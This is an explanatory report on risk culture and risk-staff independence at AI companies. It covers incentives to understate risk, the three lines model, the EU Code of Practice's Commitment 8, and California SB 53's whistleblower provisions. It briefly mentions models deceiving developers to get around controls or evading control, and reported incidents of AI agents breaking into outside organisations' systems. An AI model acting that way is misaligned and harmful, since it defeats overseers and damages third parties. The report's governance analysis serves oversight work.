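# Internal risk culture and the independence of risk staff at AI companies: what regulators ask for and how it is assessed

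## What risk culture is and why risk staff need independence

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, some of its employees have to judge whether the model could help cause severe harm, such as a biological weapons attack, and whether its safeguards are strong enough. Risk culture means the shared habits and incentives that determine how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on such risks. Banking supervisors took up the subject after the 2008 financial crisis, and regulators in the EU and California now make related demands of AI companies.

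On a Friday, an employee at an AI company might still have to sign the risk assessment before a model can be released on Tuesday. One set of tests gave an unclear result, and repeating it properly would take two weeks. The employee's manager has promised the chief executive that the model will be released on Tuesday. The manager also writes the employee's annual review and proposes the bonus, and much of the employee's wealth is in company shares that would gain value from a successful launch. The employee must choose between writing "low risk" and "not yet known", though nobody has asked for a false statement.

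### Culture, policy and safeguards

The company's safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding how to respond, may cover this situation well. It may require the tests, the signature and even a delay when results are unclear. But the employee probably knows what happened to the last person who asked for a delay, and an outsider can't learn that from reading the framework.

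The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, calls weak risk culture a root cause of the 2008 crisis. Its guidance for supervisors, FSB (2014), describes risk culture as an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours towards risk awareness, risk-taking and risk management. The guidance does not set a single target culture for every bank. In Starling Insights' review of opinion on financial supervision, one participant warned that governance can look robust on paper while unwritten norms undermine it.

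Risk culture differs from technical safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, training that makes a model refuse certain requests, and security controls that protect the model from theft. Culture affects whether anyone tests the filter hard, reports that it failed and gets the release postponed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns against the temptation among engineers to treat culture as one more safeguard, because a culture can't be installed like an operating system. Norms can make it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe.

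### Four properties

The employees who matter most here are risk staff, who assess, monitor or report on the risks of a company's models rather than build or sell them. They are independent to the extent that the people whose work they judge cannot control them or put pressure on them through their pay or careers. The employee in the example has very little independence.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) counts an external party, such as an outside evaluator, as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Employees cannot meet that standard, so their independence is a matter of degree. It depends on who sets their pay, who can dismiss them, and who can overrule them without giving reasons.

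Four properties make the idea of a sound risk culture concrete enough to examine:

1. Open challenge of decisions. Staff can dispute a decision about a model's risks in front of people who still have the power to change it.
2. Protected concern channels. A concern channel is any route by which a worker can report a safety problem, inside the company or to an authority. Protection means that the worker suffers no retaliation for using it, whether dismissal, demotion, legal action or a bad review.
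3. Independent risk staff, in the sense just given.
4. Pay that does not reward understatement. Neither salary, bonus nor shares leave risk staff better off for reporting a risk as lower than they believe it to be.

Each of these is weak without the others. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued in an emergency teleconference that the cold could make the rubber seals in the rocket boosters fail. The right people heard their specific technical objection, but the engineers had no power to stop the launch. It went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

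Kroll and colleagues warn, based on cases like this, that a critic who lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may supply only the appearance of scrutiny. They also cite experiments showing that having one team member play devil's advocate has limited effect when the others see the dissent as a procedural exercise. A company that appoints an official sceptic and changes nothing else should expect a similarly limited effect.

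### The three lines model

Large companies, especially banks, commonly organise this work through the three lines model, which divides duties among those who own a risk, those who monitor and challenge it, and internal auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the IIA replaced its earlier position paper with a revised Statement of Position on 8 July 2026 but kept the core structure. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out how an AI company could fill each line, and the examples below follow that allocation.

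| Line | Duty | Example at an AI company | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Owns the risk and manages it while building and selling the product | A research lead whose team trains the model, tests it along the way and adds a filter when a test shows a danger | The executive in charge of research or products |
| Second | Supports, monitors and challenges the first line | A risk specialist who advises on how to run the tests, rereads the results and objects when the conclusion goes further than the evidence | A chief risk officer, who belongs to management |
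| Third | Internal audit: checks the work of both | An auditor with no part in any release who picks three past ones and checks whether staff followed the safety framework | The board, usually through its audit committee |

The employee with the Tuesday deadline has a second-line job but works under the same terms as first-line staff. A better reporting line would help, and the IIA's model allows the heads of second-line functions to report directly to the board, but it would not remove the problem. In its earlier position paper, the IIA said that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because their advice and challenge feed into management's own decisions. Independence is a defining feature of only the third line, internal audit. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, meets that person without management present, and ensures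 that auditors have access to people and data.

The chief risk officer tells the board how high the risk is, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. This division of labour matters because non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee.

Nobody knows how well the model works, though it is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, only studies of internal audit on its own. One of these, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at German multinationals, found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the result measures only perception. Schuett also reviews the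 standard criticisms of the model. Second-line staff work too closely with the profit-seeking first line and gradually adopt its attitudes. They may lack the expertise to challenge first-line staff, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Having three layers of control can also lead each layer to assume that another is dealing with a problem.

The model can still be useful to an AI company because it sets out who should check whom, but a person's position in it matters less than what they stand to gain or lose.

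### When shading an estimate pays

Shading an estimate means reporting a risk as lower than one believes it is. Risk staff can usually do this without lying, by leaving out a test, treating an unclear result as noise or choosing a more favorable assumption. Kroll and colleagues describe something similar at Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bond portfolio, it responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

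AI companies give their staff reasons to play down risks. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people developing it, and that they may play down worrying results, "consciously or not". Safety frameworks also commit companies to pause when safeguards are inadequate. A pause is extremely costly, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate.

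A small calculation shows how such an incentive works. The numbers are illustrative and come from no company. Suppose the employee believes that the risk is too high for release. Shading the estimate lets the launch go ahead and earns a bonus of 0.2 years' pay. If someone finds out, the employee keeps the bonus but loses one year's pay. With *p* as the chance of detection, the expected gain from shading, in years of pay, is

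0.2 − (*p* × 1).

This is positive whenever *p* is below 0.2. At a 10% chance of detection, the employee gains 0.1 years' pay on average, or about five weeks' wages. At 30%, the employee loses the same amount on average. More generally, the employee gains on average from shading when the chance of detection is below the total reward for shading divided by the cost of being found out.

| Illustrative terms | Shading pays when the chance of detection is below |
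|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.2 years' pay, penalty of one year's pay | 20% |
| Bonus cut to 0.1 | 10% |
| No bonus | Never |
| No bonus, but the launch adds 0.3 to the value of the employee's shares | 30% |
| Bonus of 0.2, and an honest high estimate brings a bad review that costs 0.1 | 30% |

Removing the launch bonus ends the temptation for risk staff to shade their assessments only if no other incentive replaces it. The fourth row shows that a company that pays largely in shares could abolish every launch bonus and leave risk staff with a stronger reason to shade their assessments than before. The last row shows that fear of a bad review moves the threshold exactly as a larger bonus would, which is why protection from retaliation belongs in the same discussion as pay.

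The other remedy is to raise the chance of detection. Someone has to check the reasoning, because outcomes alone won't expose shading. If the true chance of a serious incident is 2% and the employee writes 0.5%, nothing happens in 98 releases out of 100 and the estimate looks fine. Even an incident would not prove bad faith, since events with a 0.5% chance do occur. If a second assessor redoes one assessment in three and always recognises shading, the chance of detection is 33% and shading is no longer worthwhile. If a less skilled assessor recognises it only half the time, the chance drops to about 17% and shading becomes worthwhile again.

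Field studies are needed to show how far real assessors respond to pay in this way. The calculation also leaves out most of what could affect the employee's judgment that Friday. The employee may believe in the company's mission and think that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. They may also feel loyal to colleagues who have worked on the model for months. The unclear result may be noise, and competent people can honestly disagree about that. The deadline leaves little time to think. On the other hand, some people would not shade an estimate for any bonus.

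Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, contrast these motives with the "amoral calculator" model, in which people weigh costs and benefits and knowingly break safety norms. Their alternative comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*. Engineers had seen the booster seals erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. A slipping launch schedule then reversed the burden of proof, so anyone who wanted to wait had to prove the launch unsafe. The people who approved the launch were competent and believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures in AI companies, where each model released without disaster makes the next release easier to approve. Their evidence for this is an analogy with three disasters, which they chose because the records are rich. They accept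 that such cases can show how drift happens, but not how often it ends in failure.

Still, the point changes what independence is for, because honest risk staff need it as much as those tempted to shade their estimates. Detection and flat pay work on people who know they are shading, but do little about a team that has convinced itself the risk is low. That team needs someone who isn't responsible for the schedule and loses nothing if the launch is delayed, and who can ask for evidence that the model is safe and hold the release until it arrives.

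### Why culture is hard to regulate

A regulator can read a company's safety framework or rerun a test on its model, but the evidence about its culture is inside the company. The company produces most of this evidence itself, including staff surveys, logs of concerns, bonus rules and minutes of release meetings. An empty log of concerns could mean that the company has few problems or that staff are afraid to report them.

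Banking supervisors have worked on risk culture for more than a decade, but participants in the stocktake by Starling Insights said that culture still has no agreed definition and that supervisors lack a common body of evidence for showing whether a bank manages it well. One participant argued that supervisors need a clear mandate to look past policies and codes to actual practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly says that auditors of AI companies should check not only whether safety policies exist, but also whether a company's culture leads staff to look for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident.

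Without that kind of access, outsiders grade documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, and 8 of them got 10% or less for risk culture. On a related criterion, xAI received 50%, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models. A company can easily write that sentence whether or not the employee on Friday could delay the launch.

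## What the EU Code of Practice asks for

EU rules reach individual employees mainly through Commitment 8 in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The chapter is for companies whose models carry systemic risk, which the EU AI Act defines as large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text.

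Under Commitment 8, companies that sign the Code promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The Code describes in detail how to keep the first promise and lists examples for the last.

### Measure 8.1: who is responsible

Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities that a company must divide among its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external assurance providers. It also describes arrangements that count as fulfilling the measure, with lighter terms for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up.

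| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure | Lighter terms for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One board member |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or products, and who pass narrower duties to operational managers | None |
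| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring the risk processes, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the risk processes are adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or sub-committee, with support from internal audit or an equivalent | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

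The Code's division of responsibilities is close to the three lines model. The first line owns the risks, the second handles support and monitoring, and the third provides assurance. A board committee oversees all three.

The strictest condition is that the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. Risk assessments fall under the same executive, so a company whose head of product supervised the employee in the example would not have the arrangement that Measure 8.1 describes. It would have to move the employee's work under a chief risk officer or someone in a similar post.

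Barring the executive with the monitoring task from research or product work would help, but it leaves gaps. The two executives probably answer to the same chief executive, who can side with the one who promised a launch date. The measure does not specify who sets the pay of the staff below them. The sentence on small firms requires an executive with the monitoring task but does not repeat the ban on combining it with research or product work. The ban is also only part of an arrangement that is presumed to define responsibilities clearly, so a large company could try to show that it had defined them clearly another way.

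The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of the whole commitment. According to its abstract, it interprets the three measures by their wording, context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It covers the other two measures in less depth, on the grounds that Measure 8.1 most needs clarification. That is debatable, since Measure 8.1 is the only one of the three with a defined way to fulfil it. The abstract presents the results as practical recommendations and does not describe them as official guidance.

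### Measure 8.2: resources

Under Measure 8.2, a company's management bodies must oversee the resources that go to people with responsibilities for systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum list, so a company can't leave out any of the four.

Computing power matters because testing a large model uses chips that the company could otherwise use to train or run its products. With more chips and colleagues, the employee might repeat the unclear test in three days instead of two weeks, and would then ask for a much shorter delay. Access to information lets assessors see more than the developers choose to share.

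The measure requires "appropriate" resources but sets no amounts. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. For each model, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The report must describe, among other things, the access and resources that the signatory's internal evaluation teams had. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

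### Measure 8.3: risk culture

Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and to taking appropriate measures to ensure that people with responsibilities for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure gives seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture, several of which resemble the FSB's guidance for bank supervisors.

1. Leaders set the tone. The example in the text is that leadership clearly communicates the safety framework to staff. A presentation by the chief executive would match that example. It would do little for the employee if everyone also knew that the chief executive had never accepted a delay.

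2. The company allows clear communication and challenge of decisions about systemic risk. To use this, staff need to know who will decide, when, and on what evidence, early enough to object. "Allowing" is a weak verb here, because a manager can allow an objection and then ignore it. Nothing in the wording requires the decision-maker to answer or to record the objection.

3. Incentives and "sufficient independence" discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. This item bears most directly on the employee's bonus, shares and annual review. A company that took it seriously would have to work out what its assessors gain from a launch and who can hold a delay against them. The item covers all staff involved in assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so it includes the engineer who builds a filter as well as the risk specialist who checks it. It does not mention shares, and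 it leaves open how much independence is sufficient.

4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework. The company therefore has to run a survey and get good answers. The text sets no pass mark or frequency, and the company may run the survey itself.

5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately. By this standard an empty log of concerns is a bad sign. To show that it acted on reports, a company needs a record of what happened after each one.

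6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example by publishing it on its website. An outsider can check the website easily, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) already uses this item as a yardstick when it rates companies. But the item says little about what the policy should contain.

7. The company does not retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks from its models. The text counts even a hostile work environment as retaliation. The person must have acquired the information through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

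The last item concerns information that reaches authorities, so it would not cover an employee who objects only to a manager and then gets a bad review. That employee has to rely on the vaguer items about challenge, independence and reporting channels. It is also unclear whether the last item protects someone who goes to the press, because it refers to "publishing or providing information" and the later phrase "to competent authorities" may apply to both verbs.

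The third indicator has to cover both independence and pay in a single line, while protected concern channels get most of the last four.

### Which parts of Measure 8.3 are binding

The seven items are "examples of indicators", and the drafters joined them with "and/or". On a literal reading, no single item is compulsory, and a company could offer other kinds of evidence. The glossary supports this reading, because the drafters used its term for a minimum when they listed responsibilities in Measure 8.1 and resources in Measure 8.2, but used "examples" for risk culture. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats the items as illustrations in its summary of the chapter.

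If the chief executive presents the safety framework every January and the personnel department emails the whistleblower policy to all staff, the company could claim two of the seven indicators with perhaps a day's work, without changing the choice the employee faces.

A company that relied on a presentation and an email to show a healthy risk culture would be taking a chance. The two general duties in Measure 8.3 bind every signatory, and "appropriate" measures must be suitable and necessary for their purpose. The Code's recitals also call for interpreting it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The company could hardly claim a healthy risk culture if staff were afraid to report problems and managers punished those who did. The text gives an assessor little help with cases between that extreme and a clearly sound culture.

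### What changed in the final draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025, included risk culture in Commitment II.10 and had a separate commitment on retaliation.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to fulfil the risk culture measure | Following certain existing standards, such as a section of the US risk management framework for AI, was enough | No standard is enough by itself |
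| Attitude to risk | Neither inappropriately risk-seeking, nor risk-ignorant, nor risk-averse | "Reasoned and balanced" |
| Incentives | Rewards for caution and for flagging risks, as examples | Incentives and sufficient independence, so that staff assess risk without bias |
| Internal audit | Organisationally independent of executive management and in line with industry best practice | An internal audit function "or equivalent", with "appropriate" assurance work |
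| Support for the risk executive | A central risk function and other teams, as appropriate | Not mentioned in Measure 8.1 |
| Retaliation | A separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who inform authorities | One of seven example indicators, with more people and more kinds of harm covered |
| Yearly notice to workers | The AI Office's mailbox for reports, if it exists | The company's own whistleblower protection policy |

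The final text is stronger on independence. In the third draft, the item on incentives was about discouraging excessive risk-taking, and the drafters had not yet mentioned the independence of staff or unbiased assessment. The final text also removes the general risk management standards. Under the third draft, a company could fulfil the risk culture measure by following one of these, regardless of what its staff thought of the result. The drafters had added the standards because some stakeholders found the second draft too prescriptive and many wanted to know which existing standards would count. Without them, signatories have less certainty, but the AI Office can ask more about what happens in practice.

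The third draft would have made internal auditors organisationally independent of the executives they examine, which is the defining feature of the third line. In the final version, assurance still goes to the board or another independent body, but the text no longer explicitly requires auditors to be independent of those executives.

The final text strengthens the provision on retaliation in some ways and weakens it in another. It covers "any person" with information from work for the company, which should include contractors and former employees, and it lists the kinds of harm that count. But it gives non-retaliation only as an example, whereas the third draft bound every signatory not to retaliate. The drafters called that requirement "modest". They explained in a note, as they did for other changes, that they had included it partly because stakeholders worried that the EU's Whistleblower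 Directive would not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees. The final version of Commitment 8 has no such note and gives no reason for the change.

*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes a similar loosening in the chapter's rules on safety frameworks, with less detail in the final text and more reliance on general principles. The memo suggests that the Commission may hope companies will settle the details among themselves. For risk culture, that would leave the companies being assessed to set much of the standard.

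### A voluntary code and a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies may use any other appropriate method.

Under the Code's stated objectives, a signatory's adherence is not conclusive evidence that it complies with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) attributes this to the Act itself, which lets companies rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in 2026, also removed the Commission's power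 to give a code general validity. A company with the arrangements in Measure 8.1 can therefore presume that it has fulfilled that measure, but not that it has complied with the Act.

Article 55 does not mention risk culture, so to act against a company over its culture, the AI Office would probably have to show that the culture made the company's assessment or mitigation of systemic risk inadequate. A survey in which many staff said they were afraid to raise concerns might prompt such a case but probably would not be enough to prove it.

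OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Safety and Security chapter, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In February 2026, GPAI Safeguards, an unofficial tracking site, also listed Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. It recorded that xAI had signed only this one of the three chapters, so Commitment 8 still applies to it in full. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed either. These non-signatories must still meet Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market, but they have not made the promises in Commitment 8.

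### What the AI Office can demand

A signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and the AI Office receives that framework. The framework may also give a high-level account of risk culture, but no comparable document covers the details, so the AI Office has to ask for them.

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and to provide this information on request. The Code's glossary counts governance measures, expressly including those in Commitment 8, as mitigation. The AI Office can therefore reasonably ask a signatory how it sets its assessors' incentives, or what it did after a poor staff survey. Signatories do not have to keep the material in one place and may compile it after a request, which gives them some room to choose what to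 show.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office lacks a crucial kind of evidence. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. An employee's choice between "low risk" and "not yet known" is one such decision. Measure 10.1 partly addresses this problem for signatories, since it covers "key decisions". But the Code does not define a key decision, and a company may not consider one employee's judgment worth recording.

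Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to Martino Lena, its main powers are to demand documentation (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

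The AI Office began using these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered the security and risks of advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web.

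The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations, after finding the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Some legal experts dispute that the AI Act covers these incidents.

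None of these accounts mentions risk culture or the independence of risk staff. As of early December 2026, no request, finding or official guidance from the AI Office on Commitment 8 is public. The Commission's October analysis is the closest to an official interpretation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work on 16 November. The office may be examining governance in private, but companies do not yet have an example of what it would accept as a healthy risk culture or reject as a poor one.

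Staffing at the AI Office may be one constraint, because finding out whether a company's staff believe in its safety framework takes an official far more time than reading the framework. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

### Reporting to the AI Office from inside a company

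Employees can supply some of what is missing. In a July 2025 statement, the same experts called existing legal protections for AI whistleblowers limited and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for them. They wanted its users to have the same rights as people who report to national authorities, including deadlines for a response, options for public disclosure and clear rules on trade secrets. They also asked for anonymous communication and publicity for the channel.

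The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the case falls under its authority. It reports what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

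This meets the experts' requests for anonymity and deadlines. On its page about the tool, the European Commission also promises confidentiality and internal procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities. The page does not explain when someone may go public or what happens if a report contains trade secrets, both of which an employee would want to know before submitting a confidential test result.

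The tool also handles violations of the AI Act, but an assessor may believe that a model is dangerous without being able to name a rule the company has broken. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends that laws specifically protect disclosures about catastrophic risks. In the EU, Article 55 is broad enough to narrow this gap somewhat, because failing to assess or mitigate a systemic risk is itself a violation.

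Confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who used the tool in its first eight months. The EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. According to the summary in the Code's third draft, the Directive requires secure internal channels, an impartial person or department to handle reports, an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. It also prohibits all forms of retaliation. These protections do not depend on the Code. Its recitals confirm that Measure 8.3 does not affect them, so employees in the EU keep them even under a weak reading of the seventh indicator.

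Staff outside the EU can apparently use the tool, since neither the Commission's page nor Pingen's account limits it to people in the EU, but their protection afterwards is much less clear. The Directive takes effect through the national laws of member states, so a risk assessor who lost a job in California would have to find a way to invoke one of those laws against an American employer, probably under an American contract. The seventh indicator has no territorial limit, but it is an example in a voluntary code and gives the assessor no obvious right to sue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all headquartered in the United States, so for many of the people who assess their models, protection against dismissal depends mainly on American law.

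## What California and other US laws ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives some AI workers rights that they can enforce in court. The worker provisions are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code. Most of the Act deals with documents that developers must publish or send to the state.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It imposes extra duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

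### Who can report what

California already had a general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers any employee with reasonable cause to believe that an employer is breaking the law (text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, 2026). The Institute for Law and AI points out that a special law for AI workers would add little unless it also protected reports of dangers that don't involve lawbreaking.

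SB 53 adds that protection, but only for "covered employees". These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death, injury or property loss
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
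- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and catastrophic risk materially rises

It is not yet clear how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad reading that includes anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent theft of the weights, and a narrow reading that includes only the safety staff who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to choose between them, so an employee might learn whether they were covered only after losing their job and suing.

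A covered employee can report that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade control.

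LawAI regards the threshold as unprecedented and hard to calculate, and expects it to deter people from reporting. Under the Act's wording, a risk of 49 deaths falls below it. Hundreds of deaths might not count either if they happened at different times and in different ways. The Act also excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, whatever their scale. Risk staff can seldom put a reliable number on a new danger, and an employee who has written "not yet known" on a risk assessment would struggle to show that more than 50 people could die.

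San Francisco Public Press reports that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, the Act protects safety reports only after someone has been hurt. This seems to confuse two definitions. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the definition of a critical safety incident determines which employees are covered. Those employees' reports are about a danger, which need not have caused harm yet.

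California's law protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Unlike the EU Code's indicator on retaliation, this list includes managers, so a covered employee who tells a manager about a violation and then gets a bad review can sue. The list does not include the press. It may not include members of Congress, according to both LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

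### The anonymous channel and the yearly notice

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The developer must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

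The quarterly duty gives directors a source of information about risk other than the executives they oversee. It also binds companies more firmly than anything on the subject in the EU Code, because it applies whether or not they have agreed to it.

The Act does not specify who should run the channel. LawAI notes that the company's own lawyers could run it, though their duty is to the company, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. Companies can probably also work out who wrote an anonymous report, for example when only five people have seen the test result it describes, and nothing explicitly forbids them to try.

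An employee may use the channel in "good faith", but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a violation or a serious danger. Suppose an assessor honestly misreads a set of results and reports a danger that a competent colleague would have ruled out. The assessor has used the channel properly, but if the company discovers who sent the report and demotes them, LawAI reads the section as giving them no claim.

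All frontier developers, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either keep a notice posted at the workplace, with equivalents for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure that the employee acknowledges it. The statute requires only one of these, although Greenberg Traurig's summary for employers, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, presents both as compulsory. The choice matters because a company that sends individual notices has to decide who is covered and let those employees know, which a company that posts a notice can leave undecided.

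### What happens after retaliation

An employee who sues must first show, by the usual civil standard of more likely than not, that the protected report was a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate and independent reasons. That would be difficult if, for example, a manager gave an assessor good reviews for three years and a bad one a month after the report.

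A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. It must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

The section does not specify back pay or damages, and Luskin expects litigation over what employees can recover. LawAI and Greenberg Traurig both think damages are available. Their view is supported by the Act, which makes its remedies cumulative with those in other California laws. Luskin also notes that the Act allows arbitration agreements, so an employer may be able to keep a dispute out of open court.

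According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The Act's penalties of up to $1 million are for other violations: failing to publish or send required documents, making false or misleading statements, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee is more likely to deter a large company than the fine.

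### One release and three workers

Suppose a large developer's published framework requires staff to repeat any inconclusive safety test before release, but the company releases a model without repeating one.

An evaluator on the risk team believes that this breaches the framework. The Act requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so breaching the framework also violates the law. The evaluator can report it to a manager, the attorney general or the internal channel, and doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. If a court decided that the evaluator was not a covered employee, section 1102.5 would still apply, because it protects any employee who reports a violation.

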